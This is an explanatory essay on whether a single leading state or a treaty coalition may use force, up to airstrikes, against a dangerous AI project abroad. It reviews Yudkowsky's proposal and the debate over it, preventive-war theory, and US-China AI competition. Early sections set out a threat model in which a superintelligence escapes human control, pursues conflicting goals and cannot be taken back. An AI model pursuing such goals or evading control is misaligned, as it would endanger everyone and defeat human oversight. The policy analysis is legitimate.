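# Who may stop a dangerous AI project by force: one leading state or an international coalition?

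## What would it mean to stop an AI project by force?

The use of force against artificial intelligence (AI) becomes a problem in international security when a government concludes that an AI project in another country is too dangerous to continue and considers disabling or destroying it. The idea drew wide attention in 2023, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and it has since appeared in draft treaties.

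Much of the dispute is about authority. In unilateral action, one state disables or destroys another's AI project without prior approval from any shared body. In coalition enforcement, states act against a project under rules and procedures that several of them agreed on in advance.

### Why one project might endanger everyone

People who take seriously the idea of stopping an AI project by force mostly do so because of a forecast. AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across a wide range of mental tasks. Some researchers expect superintelligence (ASI), AI much better than humans at all mental tasks, to follow soon after. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argue that developers have little understanding of how their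 systems work and no robust way to steer them. They think a superintelligence built under these conditions could pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and that people could not take back control because it would outdo them in every strategically relevant activity. They consider this the default outcome and human extinction its likely result.

If warnings about losing control of AI are correct, it hardly matters whose project it is. A system that escapes control in Tennessee endangers people in Shanghai as much as people in Memphis, and countries with no AI industry have as much at stake as the country that built it.

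A government may also fear that a rival will keep full control of its AI and use it to win a decisive military advantage. That would threaten the rival's competitors more than humanity as a whole. Either fear could lead a government to attack the same building, and outsiders would have trouble telling which one motivated the attack.

Doubters of the forecast say that superintelligence may be far off, or that engineers may learn to control it in time. They also say that progress may come gradually and from many developers at once, in which case destroying one project would not remove the danger, because the others would continue. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that a state that built AGI would gain wealth or influence only by applying it to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives,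 and that it might sometimes fail to do so. This considerably weakens the fear that a rival would become dominant. It weakens the fear of extinction much less, and CNAS itself counts large-scale loss of control among the five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. The report also urges the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, so even a fairly sceptical analysis treats intervention as something to plan for.

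Bombing a data center would almost certainly cause harm, but we can only estimate the harm it is meant to prevent. A strike looks reasonable only to someone who thinks that catastrophe is fairly likely or that the strike is unlikely to start a war.

### Three responses to a rival's AI

Suppose a government has strong evidence that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and sees this as a threat. Broadly, it can accept the deployment, seek an agreement before it happens, or coerce the rival into stopping.

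Acceptance means letting the rival go ahead, perhaps under protest. It is the only realistic choice for most small and middling states. Great powers have chosen it too. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the atomic bomb or, later, the hydrogen bomb. Acceptance avoids an immediate conflict, but it lets the rival decide by itself how much safety testing is enough and what the system is for.

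The parties to an agreement would settle those matters jointly. One clause might forbid deployment until the developer can show that the system does what its makers intend. Another might limit the system's uses. That would be harder to negotiate, because medical research would raise few objections, weapons research would raise many, and much of fundamental physics would fall somewhere in between. The leaders of the United States and China discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, as CNAS notes, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

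Any such agreement needs verification, which means using inspection, monitoring or intelligence to check that each state complies. Inspectors could count chips, and satellites could watch construction and power use. Two states could hold joint keys, so that neither could start a large training run without the other's consent. Nuclear and chemical arms control set a precedent for intrusive inspection, but it is an open question whether such access would reassure rivals enough in the case of AI.

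Coercion means inflicting losses or damage, or threatening to. It is attractive because one state can do it without anyone's consent. But a rich and determined target can usually absorb the pressure or work around it, so coercion often does little more than delay the project. When a measure fails, the state using it is tempted to try a harsher one.

In practice, states combine agreements with coercion. An agreement with no penalty for cheating requires a lot of trust, while a threat with no agreement leaves the target unsure what it must do to be left alone. Most of the differences between unilateral action and coalition enforcement arise because a state acting alone uses coercion without an agreement, while a coalition uses it to enforce one.

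### Why a data center can be a target

Stopping an AI project by force requires a physical target. Research ideas are hard to target because they exist in people's heads and in files that are easy to copy. Compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, is easier to target because it comes from specialized chips in large data centers. Engineers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Barnett and Scher point out that training a leading model takes so many FLOP that it requires many thousands of advanced chips.

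Chips in such numbers use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, and the cooling equipment is visible from space. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia using commercial satellite images. They identified the type, size and number of cooling units on each building, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated that the computers in the four buildings could use 286 megawatts. Three of the buildings appeared to be running, based on signs such as water vapor above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades. Using Huawei's chip sales and the dates the buildings came into use, they estimated that these three held chips equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a common unit of comparison.

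The same work shows how rough such knowledge is. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a factor of nearly four. The campus also has a northern zone with nearly identical three-story buildings but far fewer cooling towers, and Cottier and Bye think it unlikely that powerful AI chips are inside. Anyone who chose targets by counting buildings would pick wrong ones. An observer also can't tell from cooling towers what the chips are computing. They may be training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one, and only training resembles the danger that the argument for force is about.

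A project's hardware may be outside its own country. Chinese companies have been renting advanced American chips in data centers abroad, so an attack on a Chinese project could strike the territory of an uninvolved state. Barnett and Scher add that projects could become less visible than they are now. If developers learned to train dangerous systems on far fewer chips, there might be no conspicuous building to watch or bomb.

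### Who could act, and by what means

The simplest candidate is one leading state, which in most discussions is the United States. It has the intelligence services and the weapons, and it can act without anyone else's vote.

Two great powers could also act together, as Washington hoped to do with Moscow against China's nuclear program in 1963. Such a deal falls between action by one state and action by a coalition. More than one state has consented, but if the two powers improvise the deal for a single occasion, third countries have no chance to learn the rules beforehand or help write them. A treaty coalition would have rules set in advance and a procedure for deciding whether someone had violated them. The UN Security Council can authorize force on behalf of the whole United Nations, but each of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Because the United States and China are both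 permanent members, the Council could not authorize force against the projects that matter most unless those projects' own governments gave way.

The means of stopping an AI project range widely, and the mildest are already in use. A state can cut a company off from the international banking system, ban chip sales to it, or order cloud providers to refuse it service. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 uses license requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power overseas. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor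 Z.AI had planned to release a flagship model in November, but the rule could push the launch into 2027. Some of that delay comes from OpenAI and Anthropic making it harder to train other models on the answers of their own more capable ones, a technique known as distillation.

These delays last months. Z.AI meanwhile released a smaller model that it says matches models roughly three to four times its size. Chip controls slow a competitor and push it to use computing power more efficiently, which is not enough for someone who believes the project must never succeed.

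The next option is a clandestine operation, which could be espionage to copy information or sabotage to damage something. A saboteur might corrupt the training data, wreck the servers or cut the power supply. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program and set the program back without ending it. More forceful options are seizing equipment and open military attack, such as Israel's bombing of a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007.

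Sabotage, seizure and attack count as force because they damage or take what the target already has, whereas sanctions and export controls only withhold things from it. A 2025 draft treaty groups sabotage, seizure and attack under the name Protective Action. A cyber operation also counts as force if it breaks something, but not if it only copies files.

Strategists also distinguish pre-emptive from preventive force. A state uses pre-emptive force when it believes an attack is about to happen, as when enemy aircraft are fueling on the runway, and preventive force when no attack is imminent but a danger may arise later. The difference matters in law because the UN Charter ties self-defense to armed attack.

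Force against a training run would nearly always be preventive. Training a model is not an attack, and the developers may mean no harm. In the loss-of-control scenario, they would cause harm by mistake. A defender of such a strike could argue that the last safe moment to act may come well before any visible attack, since a superintelligent system could not be stopped afterwards. That is a serious argument for preventive force, but it does not make the strike pre-emptive. A strike would be closer to pre-emption if a state had intelligence that a rival was about to attack with an AI system it had already finished.

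### Three yardsticks

Legitimacy, credibility and the risk of escalation are the measures by which to compare acting alone with acting together.

Legitimacy is the extent to which other states accept that a state or coalition had the right to use force. It depends largely on whether the force was legal, how good the evidence was, and how fair the procedure was. States also consider whether the enforcer accepts the same limits on its own AI projects.

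A threat is credible only if the target believes that the other side will carry it out if the target defies the demand, and will leave the target alone if it complies. A government that expects an attack whatever it does has a strong reason to speed up its project and hide it.

Escalation is when a limited action grows into a larger conflict, up to nuclear war. It depends on what the target loses, how public the loss is, and whether the target sees the strike as a single act or the start of a campaign.

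Barnett and Scher offer a rough comparison. They rate the risk of war as low under an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI, and as high if the United States races for unilateral control of AI development or if countries hold each other back by threats of sabotage. They say the halt would have international legitimacy, while the American project would break international norms. Sabotage has the advantage of needing little cooperation. These ratings are the judgment of two researchers who openly favor the halt. The halt's low rating also partly reflects the scenario's assumption that the major powers have already agreed to stop. Barnett and Scher list difficulty of implementation among the halt's drawbacks, and a fair comparison with unilateral action has to include the chance that the powers never reach an agreement.

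### Who leads, and by how much

American companies have the most capable models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Dan Wang similarly estimates a gap of six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026).

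Other accounts make the race look closer. The state newspaper China Daily put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the American lead "narrow and fragile" in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). These claims can be consistent with a longer lead, because a few points on a scale of test scores can represent many months of work. Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one index in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, after a run of new American models. General rankings can also hide weaknesses. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the same model significantly below the leaders in cyber capability, one of the skills that most worry governments.

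The gap in hardware is much wider. Wang puts US compute at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Tennessee has about fourteen times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus. Parrack considers this hardware lead a more important American advantage than a few months' lead in research, because as AI takes over more of the work, extra chips increasingly substitute for extra researchers.

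If an AI project endangers everyone in the next year or two, it will probably be an American one, and any government thinking of stopping it by force would have to take the American military into account. Discussions of this question usually assume instead that Washington would be deciding whether to stop a reckless project in another country.

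## What was proposed in 2023, and how did people react?

Yudkowsky's proposal began as an objection to a milder one. In the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023, a group of researchers and technologists asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable AI model on the market, days earlier. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules. The signatories did not discuss what to do about a country that refused.

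By March 29, the Future of Life Institute's open letter had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023). By early May it had 27,565. Nate Soares, then executive director of MIRI, signed it, but his colleague Yudkowsky did not.

### The plan in *Time*

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in TIME on March 29. He thought that a six-month pause would be better than none but that the signatories were asking for far too little.

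He believed that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. Researchers had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making a superhuman system safe could easily take half as long. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but he expected the first serious failure here to kill everyone. A six-month pause would do little if the work might take thirty years, so he wanted the halt to be indefinite and worldwide.

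Governments would shut down all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, and stop all large training runs. They would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as better algorithms let developers do more with less. "No exceptions for governments and militaries," he wrote. He preferred to exempt AIs trained only on biology problems, and not on text from the internet, but would drop that exemption if it complicated matters at all. If the United States moved first, China would have to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. Countries would immediately make multinational agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad, and would track every GPU sold.

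The last proposal on this list is the use of force. If governments learned from intelligence that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

In the next paragraph, Yudkowsky turned to nuclear war. He wanted diplomats to make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. The first statement is much stronger. Nuclear powers already run some risk of nuclear war whenever they promise to defend an ally, but the first statement, taken literally, means they should accept a full nuclear exchange if the only alternative is superintelligence.

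The plan gave few details. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the limit on computing power for training, or for the size of cluster that would justify an attack. He did not say who would assess the intelligence reports, whether a warning or sanctions would come first, or which country's aircraft would carry out the attack. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he recalled that the magazine had given him one day to write the piece.

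This was a proposal for coalition enforcement, since several states would agree on the ban before anyone used force. The force would be preventive, although Yudkowsky later wrote about destroying a data center "preemptively".

### The White House and the headlines

The forecast reached the White House briefing room the next day. Peter Doocy of Fox News, identified as the questioner by The Independent, first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signatories of the open letter wanted. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022. Doocy then cited an expert from MIRI who thought that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre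 answered that a comprehensive process was in place, and a little later thanked him for the drama. They discussed whether to take the forecast seriously, but neither mentioned airstrikes, and the administration made no commitments.

Journalists emphasized different parts of the article. Business Insider led with the demand to "shut it all down". Vice chose the nuclear passage for its headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. That headline is defensible, because Yudkowsky did rank the two dangers that way. The story is less accurate. According to its opening paragraphs, he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop their research. He actually wanted states to go ahead with an airstrike even if the other side might answer with nuclear weapons. He did not propose threatening a nuclear attack.

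### Nuclear brinkmanship

Vice also raised the most obvious objection to the plan, that it could start the war Yudkowsky asked people to accept. It pointed out that the United States had recently shot down a Chinese balloon over its territory. It was hard to imagine, Vice argued, that the country would answer an airstrike on a data center in San Antonio with less than its full military force, or that China would be more forgiving. Vice added that nuclear weapons exist and their effects are well known, whereas the superintelligence was hypothetical. The objection holds for any nuclear-armed country that stayed out of the agreement, because Yudkowsky meant the policy to apply to such countries. The example of the United States and China doesn't quite fit, because he wanted both to join.

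Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, many of whom already took the danger from AI seriously, debated the article in a thread with the same title, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. One commenter accepted that the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of catastrophe above 99 percent, as the commenter believed Yudkowsky did, but thought it was "absolutely insane" for someone who put the chance below 20 percent.

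The estimated risk of extinction matters, but how far a strike would lower that risk matters more. Suppose, for illustration, that a strike has a one-in-ten chance of starting a nuclear war and halves the chance of extinction. If extinction was nearly certain, the strike lowers the risk by about 50 percentage points. If the chance was 20 percent, the strike lowers it by only ten points, with the same one-in-ten chance of nuclear war. Someone who regards extinction as far worse than a war with survivors might still accept that, but the choice is no longer easy. If another laboratory would build the same system a year later, the strike barely lowers the risk on either estimate.

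Other critics argued that if China gave the United States six months to close OpenAI or lose its data centers, the United States would refuse, and would probably hide its computers and work faster. They also doubted that the threat would be needed, because governments frightened enough to risk a nuclear war over AI would first try many other measures, such as cutting a holdout off from chips and trade, or spending enormous sums on safety research. Yudkowsky's plan does not exclude these measures, but he hadn't included them in the article.

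### Was it a call for violence?

Mike Solana made the bluntest accusation in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, a column in his newsletter Pirate Wires that ended with the warning "You're going to get someone killed." Solana thought the AI apocalypse was speculation and the airstrikes were the only real violence under discussion. He compared people who predict extinction to people who call abortion murder. He argued that if abortion opponents truly believed someone down the street was killing babies, they would do something more drastic than talk. He did not expect Yudkowsky to take up arms, but he worried that less stable readers might.

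Solana's summary of the plan included the chip tracking and the airstrikes but left out the multinational agreements, which makes the proposal look like a demand that somebody start bombing. But he quoted the airstrike sentence correctly, and his worry about unstable readers doesn't depend on the summary.

Others had said the article called for violence before Solana's column appeared, and Yudkowsky had answered them on March 30. He wrote that politics rests on force and that writers should admit it. People who defy a law go to jail, and may be shot if they try to escape. An effective treaty may likewise mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He cited George Orwell, who thought that governments used vague language to win support for brutal policies without having to justify the harm. Yudkowsky said he had stated the harm his treaty might do so that critics could argue it was not justified.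 He rejected the word "violence", which in ordinary use means unlawful force. He added that whether force is lawful does not determine whether it is right.

Some members of the forum defended him on similar grounds. One argued that if you believe AGI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, it is not unusual to treat its spread as governments treat nuclear proliferation, and that Yudkowsky had merely been frank about what that involves. Another expected governments to try diplomacy and then economic sanctions before any bombing, and thought that smaller countries would probably give way. That order is sensible, but Yudkowsky had not set it out himself.

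The defense is weak as a general claim about treaties, because most treaties have no military penalty. When one party cheats, the others usually stop complying too or impose sanctions. The better comparison is with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, where states have occasionally bombed facilities. The defense does work against the charge of hypocrisy, because someone who supports a binding worldwide ban but refuses to discuss what happens when a country defies it has left out enforcement, the hard part of the proposal.

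### How well do the clarifications fit the text?

On March 31 Yudkowsky denied having suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to join. He had written of running a risk of nuclear exchange, by which he meant one that the other side would start. He supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first and saw no reason to use anything but conventional weapons against a data center.

The article supports him on the main point, since it doesn't propose using nuclear weapons. But it doesn't rule them out either, and the word "conventional" appears only in his clarification. When he quoted his own sentence to show what he had meant, he replaced the first half with an ellipsis. That half ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. The milder half he kept supports his reading, but the whole sentence makes it easier to see why even some sympathetic readers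 thought he wanted nuclear threats.

He was also clear that he meant force by states under a treaty. The article supports this, because only governments can carry out any part of the plan. But the airstrike is meant for a country *outside* the treaty that the attackers would be acting under. The analogy with law tends to hide this difference, since a citizen who dislikes a tax is still subject to the legislature that passed it.

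The article does not discuss private violence. The March 30 clarification addresses it with an example. Yudkowsky thought local building restrictions were wrong, but he did not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforced them.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he went further and accused opponents of fabricating quotations in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" data centers. He is right that he used neither word, and "nuking" also misstates his position. "Bombing" fairly describes destroying a building by airstrike, but it leaves out that he had in mind one data center, built in defiance of a ban that the rest of the world was keeping.

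The same essay gives a better account of lawful force than Yudkowsky gave in 2023. Ordinary people, he argued, put up with force that they can foresee and avoid and that comes from a few known sources, but they fear force that could come from anyone at any time. One reader replied that states can also use force capriciously, so state force is not always lawful in this sense. A surprise attack by one government would fail Yudkowsky's standard because the target had no known rule it could have obeyed to avoid the attack. A coalition that published its limits would come much closer to meeting it.

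### States that never signed

Participants in the forum thread disagreed about whether a treaty's members may attack a country that never joined. One said that bombing a country for ignoring an agreement it had not signed was "not a treaty enforcement mechanism". Another thought that if a country stayed out of the convention banning biological weapons and then flagrantly made them, the members would surely retaliate, perhaps with military force.

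Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and he called an alliance that declares its intent to strike an outsider "extraordinary". But he argued that a plan requiring every country to volunteer was impossible. If the danger is as great as he thinks, a rule of unanimous consent lets any one government risk everyone's life.

His argument rests much more on self-defense than on the treaty. The data center would threaten the members' own populations, so it would hardly matter what its owner had signed. That reasoning is coherent, but it holds only if the danger is real, and the frightened states would decide whether it was. A small country might want a large cluster for medical research and see no reason to ask permission from an alliance it had never joined.

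Yudkowsky imagined that Britain, the United States and China had come to believe that large training runs might kill everyone, and that Russia was building a large GPU farm and would respond to its destruction with nuclear weapons. He argued that the allies should announce well in advance that they would strike anyway, because wars start when one side misjudges what the other will do. He added that they should make this announcement even if the GPU farm was in fact harmless. This is sound advice for avoiding an accidental war, but a clear warning doesn't show that the coalition is right.

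As a precedent, Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. Forum members added Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected reactor in Syria, and one noted that neither attack had led to a war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear-armed state had attacked a state without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia. Israel also acted alone both times, on its own judgment, so these are precedents for unilateral action, whereas Yudkowsky was trying to justify force by an international coalition. Whether the law lets a coalition use force against a state outside it is a separate question.

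### The book of 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They write in its online supplement, under the heading *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, that "the use of military force by signatory nations may be required" if a state is determined to press ahead despite international pressure. They call this "not ideal" and want every effort made to warn the state beforehand. But they think saving humanity would justify limited military action, "or even war" if the other side chose to escalate.

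The main change is in how Yudkowsky and Soares expect governments to behave. In 2023 Yudkowsky did not think anyone would adopt his policy, and wrote that he expected everyone to die. In the supplement, he and Soares are more hopeful. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would want to join the ban for their own sakes. They suggest that people who picture a country breaking away are imagining a leader who sees a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think those odds are badly wrong, because nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence.

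That may be so, but a government only has to believe in the better odds to refuse, and the supplement allows that some might. It proposes a coalition too strong to defy. Russia, the holdout in the 2023 example, is now a member, alongside the United States, China, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The chance of having to strike a nuclear power is much smaller as a result, because the supplement assumes that the most dangerous holdout agrees to join.

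The supplement omits the passage about running some risk of nuclear exchange, but Yudkowsky had not abandoned the idea. In his 2026 essay, the outsider is North Korea, which he says has about fifty nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he would have diplomats tell it to shut the data center down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since that would end badly for it, and he would not let the possibility stop the strike.

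Yudkowsky and Soares also replaced the Osirak precedent with a newer one, the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025. They cite it as evidence that this sort of treaty and enforcement regime has been tried before. It is a poor example of a regime, because Washington decided to attack without an order from any treaty body. But it does show that a great power will sometimes bomb a facility to delay a technology it fears. Others have since worked out the idea in more detail. A 2025 draft treaty provides for Protective Actions by its members, and a 2026 think-tank report discusses American strikes on Chinese data centers.

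### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Solana's warning became relevant again in April 2026. According to federal charges described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then tried to set fire to the company's headquarters. Authorities said the firebomb burned an exterior gate at about 4 a.m. (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Officials said the man was carrying a document in which he wrote about humanity's "impending extinction" by AI and his plan to kill Altman. They said it also appeared to list the names of other AI executives. He pleaded not guilty to charges including attempted murder, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026).

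Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote two days after the attack that "the doomers" should look seriously at what they had "helped incite". Others pointed out that AI executives have often warned of disaster too. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI, said in an interview quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community. But he accepted that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme acts, and he wanted an active effort to prevent this. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, titled a piece *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*.

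The allegations link the suspect to the fear of extinction but not to the proposal for airstrikes. A person can pick up that fear from many sources, including the heads of AI companies. Krishnan's charge is plausible as a claim about the general mood, but no public evidence supports it as a claim about Yudkowsky's article.

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after the attack. He condemned it but mostly argued that such attacks cannot work, which he thought might persuade people whom moral arguments would not. In his view, if one executive disappears, the company appoints another, and if a company fails, its competitors buy the chips it would have bought. Shutting down 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, not save 5 percent of humanity. An individual with a truck bomb would destroy one data center while all the others kept running.

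Yudkowsky aimed this argument at individuals, but it also applies to governments. By his reasoning, a state that bombed a rival's data center while its own companies kept training AI models would start a conflict and gain only a little time.

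## Why might a leading state act alone?

A government may value even a little time if it expects a rival's next training run to be decisive. Suppose American intelligence learns that a laboratory abroad will finish training a dangerous model in three weeks. The president can order an attack within hours, while a coalition would have to meet, examine the evidence and agree. If the coalition needs unanimous consent, it can't act until its least worried member agrees, and one member that trades heavily with the target could block the decision altogether.

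A leading state might act alone to keep its plan secret, which matters more in an attack on an AI project than in an attack on a reactor. A trained model is a file of numbers, known as weights, and staff who expect an attack can copy it to another site. Every extra government that hears of the plan makes a warning more likely. If the evidence comes from a spy inside the laboratory, showing partners enough to convince them could also expose the spy. A state that acts alone avoids that risk, but nobody outside its own government checks whether the evidence is reliable.

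Few states have the aircraft, missiles or cyber tools to reach a well-defended data center in a major power. If the United States would do nearly all the fighting, its officials may ask why allies who contribute little should have a vote. But stopping a project for good takes more than an attack. AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that making advanced AI chips depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands as well as the United States. Washington can bomb a data center without those countries' help, but it would struggle to keep the owner from buying replacement chips.

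The argument from speed also has limits. A large data center takes many months to build, which leaves time to consult allies about a general rule for using force, if not about the final order to attack. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, expects that if the move to superintelligence takes months to years, a rival will probably have time to notice and respond. An unexpected jump in capabilities could still surprise the rival. Acting alone has the clearest advantage in that case, but the attacker would also have had the least time to check its facts.

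### Why a promise may not be enough

These advantages help a state that has already decided to use force. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of why a state would want to use it.

In a 1995 article, James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and both sides would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division that fighting would produce. One of his answers was that states misjudge each other's strength or resolve, partly because each has reason to bluff. Another was the commitment problem. When power is shifting, the rising state may be unable to promise credibly that it won't use its new strength later. The leading state may then prefer to fight while it can still win, even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

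In a made-up example, two states dispute something worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. A war would cost each side 10, and the winner would take everything. The leading state has an 80 percent chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 70 to it (80 percent of 100, minus the cost of 10). A year from now, its chance of winning will be only 30 percent.

If the leader waits, the rising state can offer it at most the full 10 in the first year. After that, the rising state could expect 53 from a war (70 percent of the remaining 90, minus 10), so it won't settle for less, which leaves the leader at most 37. Waiting is therefore worth at most 47 to the leader, while fighting is worth 70.

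Both states would prefer a peaceful split of 75 for the leader and 25 for the rising state. A war now would be worth only 10 to the rising state, so it would willingly promise to keep to that split. But in later years it could expect 53 by fighting, and no court could make it accept 25 instead. The leader attacks now because it knows the rising state can't be held to its promise.

The result depends heavily on how much war would harm each side. If the harm were 40 each, fighting now would be worth only 40 to the leader. The rising state would later accept as little as 23, so the leader could get as much as 77 by waiting. Peace would at least be possible, which is one reason nuclear weapons matter so much to this argument.

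### How AI could make the problem worse

Advanced AI might produce a larger and more lasting shift in power than anything the theory was built to explain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the possibility that a small early lead would compound into a much larger one. At the extreme, the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way by every instrument of power and keep that position indefinitely. In the example, the other side's later chance of winning would then fall to zero, and waiting would be worth at most 20 to that side.

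Patell and Guest give two reasons why promises of restraint would be hard to believe. First, a promise is credible only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds what even an aggressive government would gain, and the gains from dominance could be enormous. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the United States benefited. Second, even a sincere government's intentions can change, because leaders leave office and those who remain may want different things once overwhelming power is within reach.

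The shift could also come quickly. Brundage notes that the Cold War powers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and set up ways to communicate. He thinks the situation with AI could change within weeks or months, so leaders might believe they were about to pass a point of no return.

But Patell and Guest wrote about the danger that other countries would attack *the United States*. In their scenario, America is the rising power and its adversaries can't trust its promises. Because American companies are ahead, the theory implies that Beijing has a stronger reason to strike than Washington does. Washington would have the same reason only if it expected China to overtake it. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organization, mentions another possibility in work by Kreps and colleagues: a state that already had AGI might attack to stop others from catching up. Such an attack would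 be harder to present as self-protection, because its aim would be to keep a monopoly.

The commitment problem is also less severe when the threatened side is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether its rival is about to gain one, or whether the rival would use it to destroy other states. The threatened side may also expect to catch up. Patell and Guest argue that under those conditions, the rising state might prevent a war by reassuring its adversary only somewhat. It could make public commitments or, more ambitiously, take steps that would make it very difficult to threaten the adversary's survival.

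Leaders' beliefs about AI therefore matter as much as its capabilities. The newsletter Import AI concluded from the RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* that convincing officials that powerful AI will change the world may make preventive attacks more likely, but that keeping them ignorant also seems unwise.

### Stopping a danger or stopping a rival

The commitment problem explains why a state might fear what a rival will do with a working AI system, but it does not explain well the fear that the system will escape everyone's control. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a superintelligence, a promise from Beijing about how it would use its power would not reduce the danger.

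People often fail to separate the two fears. In a passage reprinted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang write that a state's survival is at risk whether its rival loses control of a powerful AI or keeps it. Both claims may be true, but the two dangers call for different remedies, and a government that cites both can justify an attack whatever the rival does about safety.

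If the danger is that a rival will lose control of its AI, the rival's own population is at risk too. Its government would have good reason to stop if it accepted the evidence, so the two sides disagree mainly about facts, and inspections or shared research could narrow that disagreement. The rival can also satisfy the demand by pausing the project or showing that the system is safe. If the leading state instead fears the rival's strength, proof of safety would add to that fear, because a reliable system is a more useful weapon, and the rival could comply only by staying weaker.

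An attacking state's conduct gives some evidence of its motive. A government worried about unsafe AI would restrain its own companies when they ran the same risks, and would object to a reckless project in an allied country. It would also have little use for a stolen copy of a system it believed nobody could control, while a government that wanted to stay ahead would take the copy.

Motives can be mixed, and a government might sincerely believe that its own engineers are careful and its rival's are not. Brundage suggests looking at standards rather than leaders' feelings. He sees a critical difference between a strike that occurs partly because no standards exist and a threat to enforce well-defined safety standards that someone has violated. A state acting alone could publish standards and follow them, but it would still be the only judge of whether its rival had broken them.

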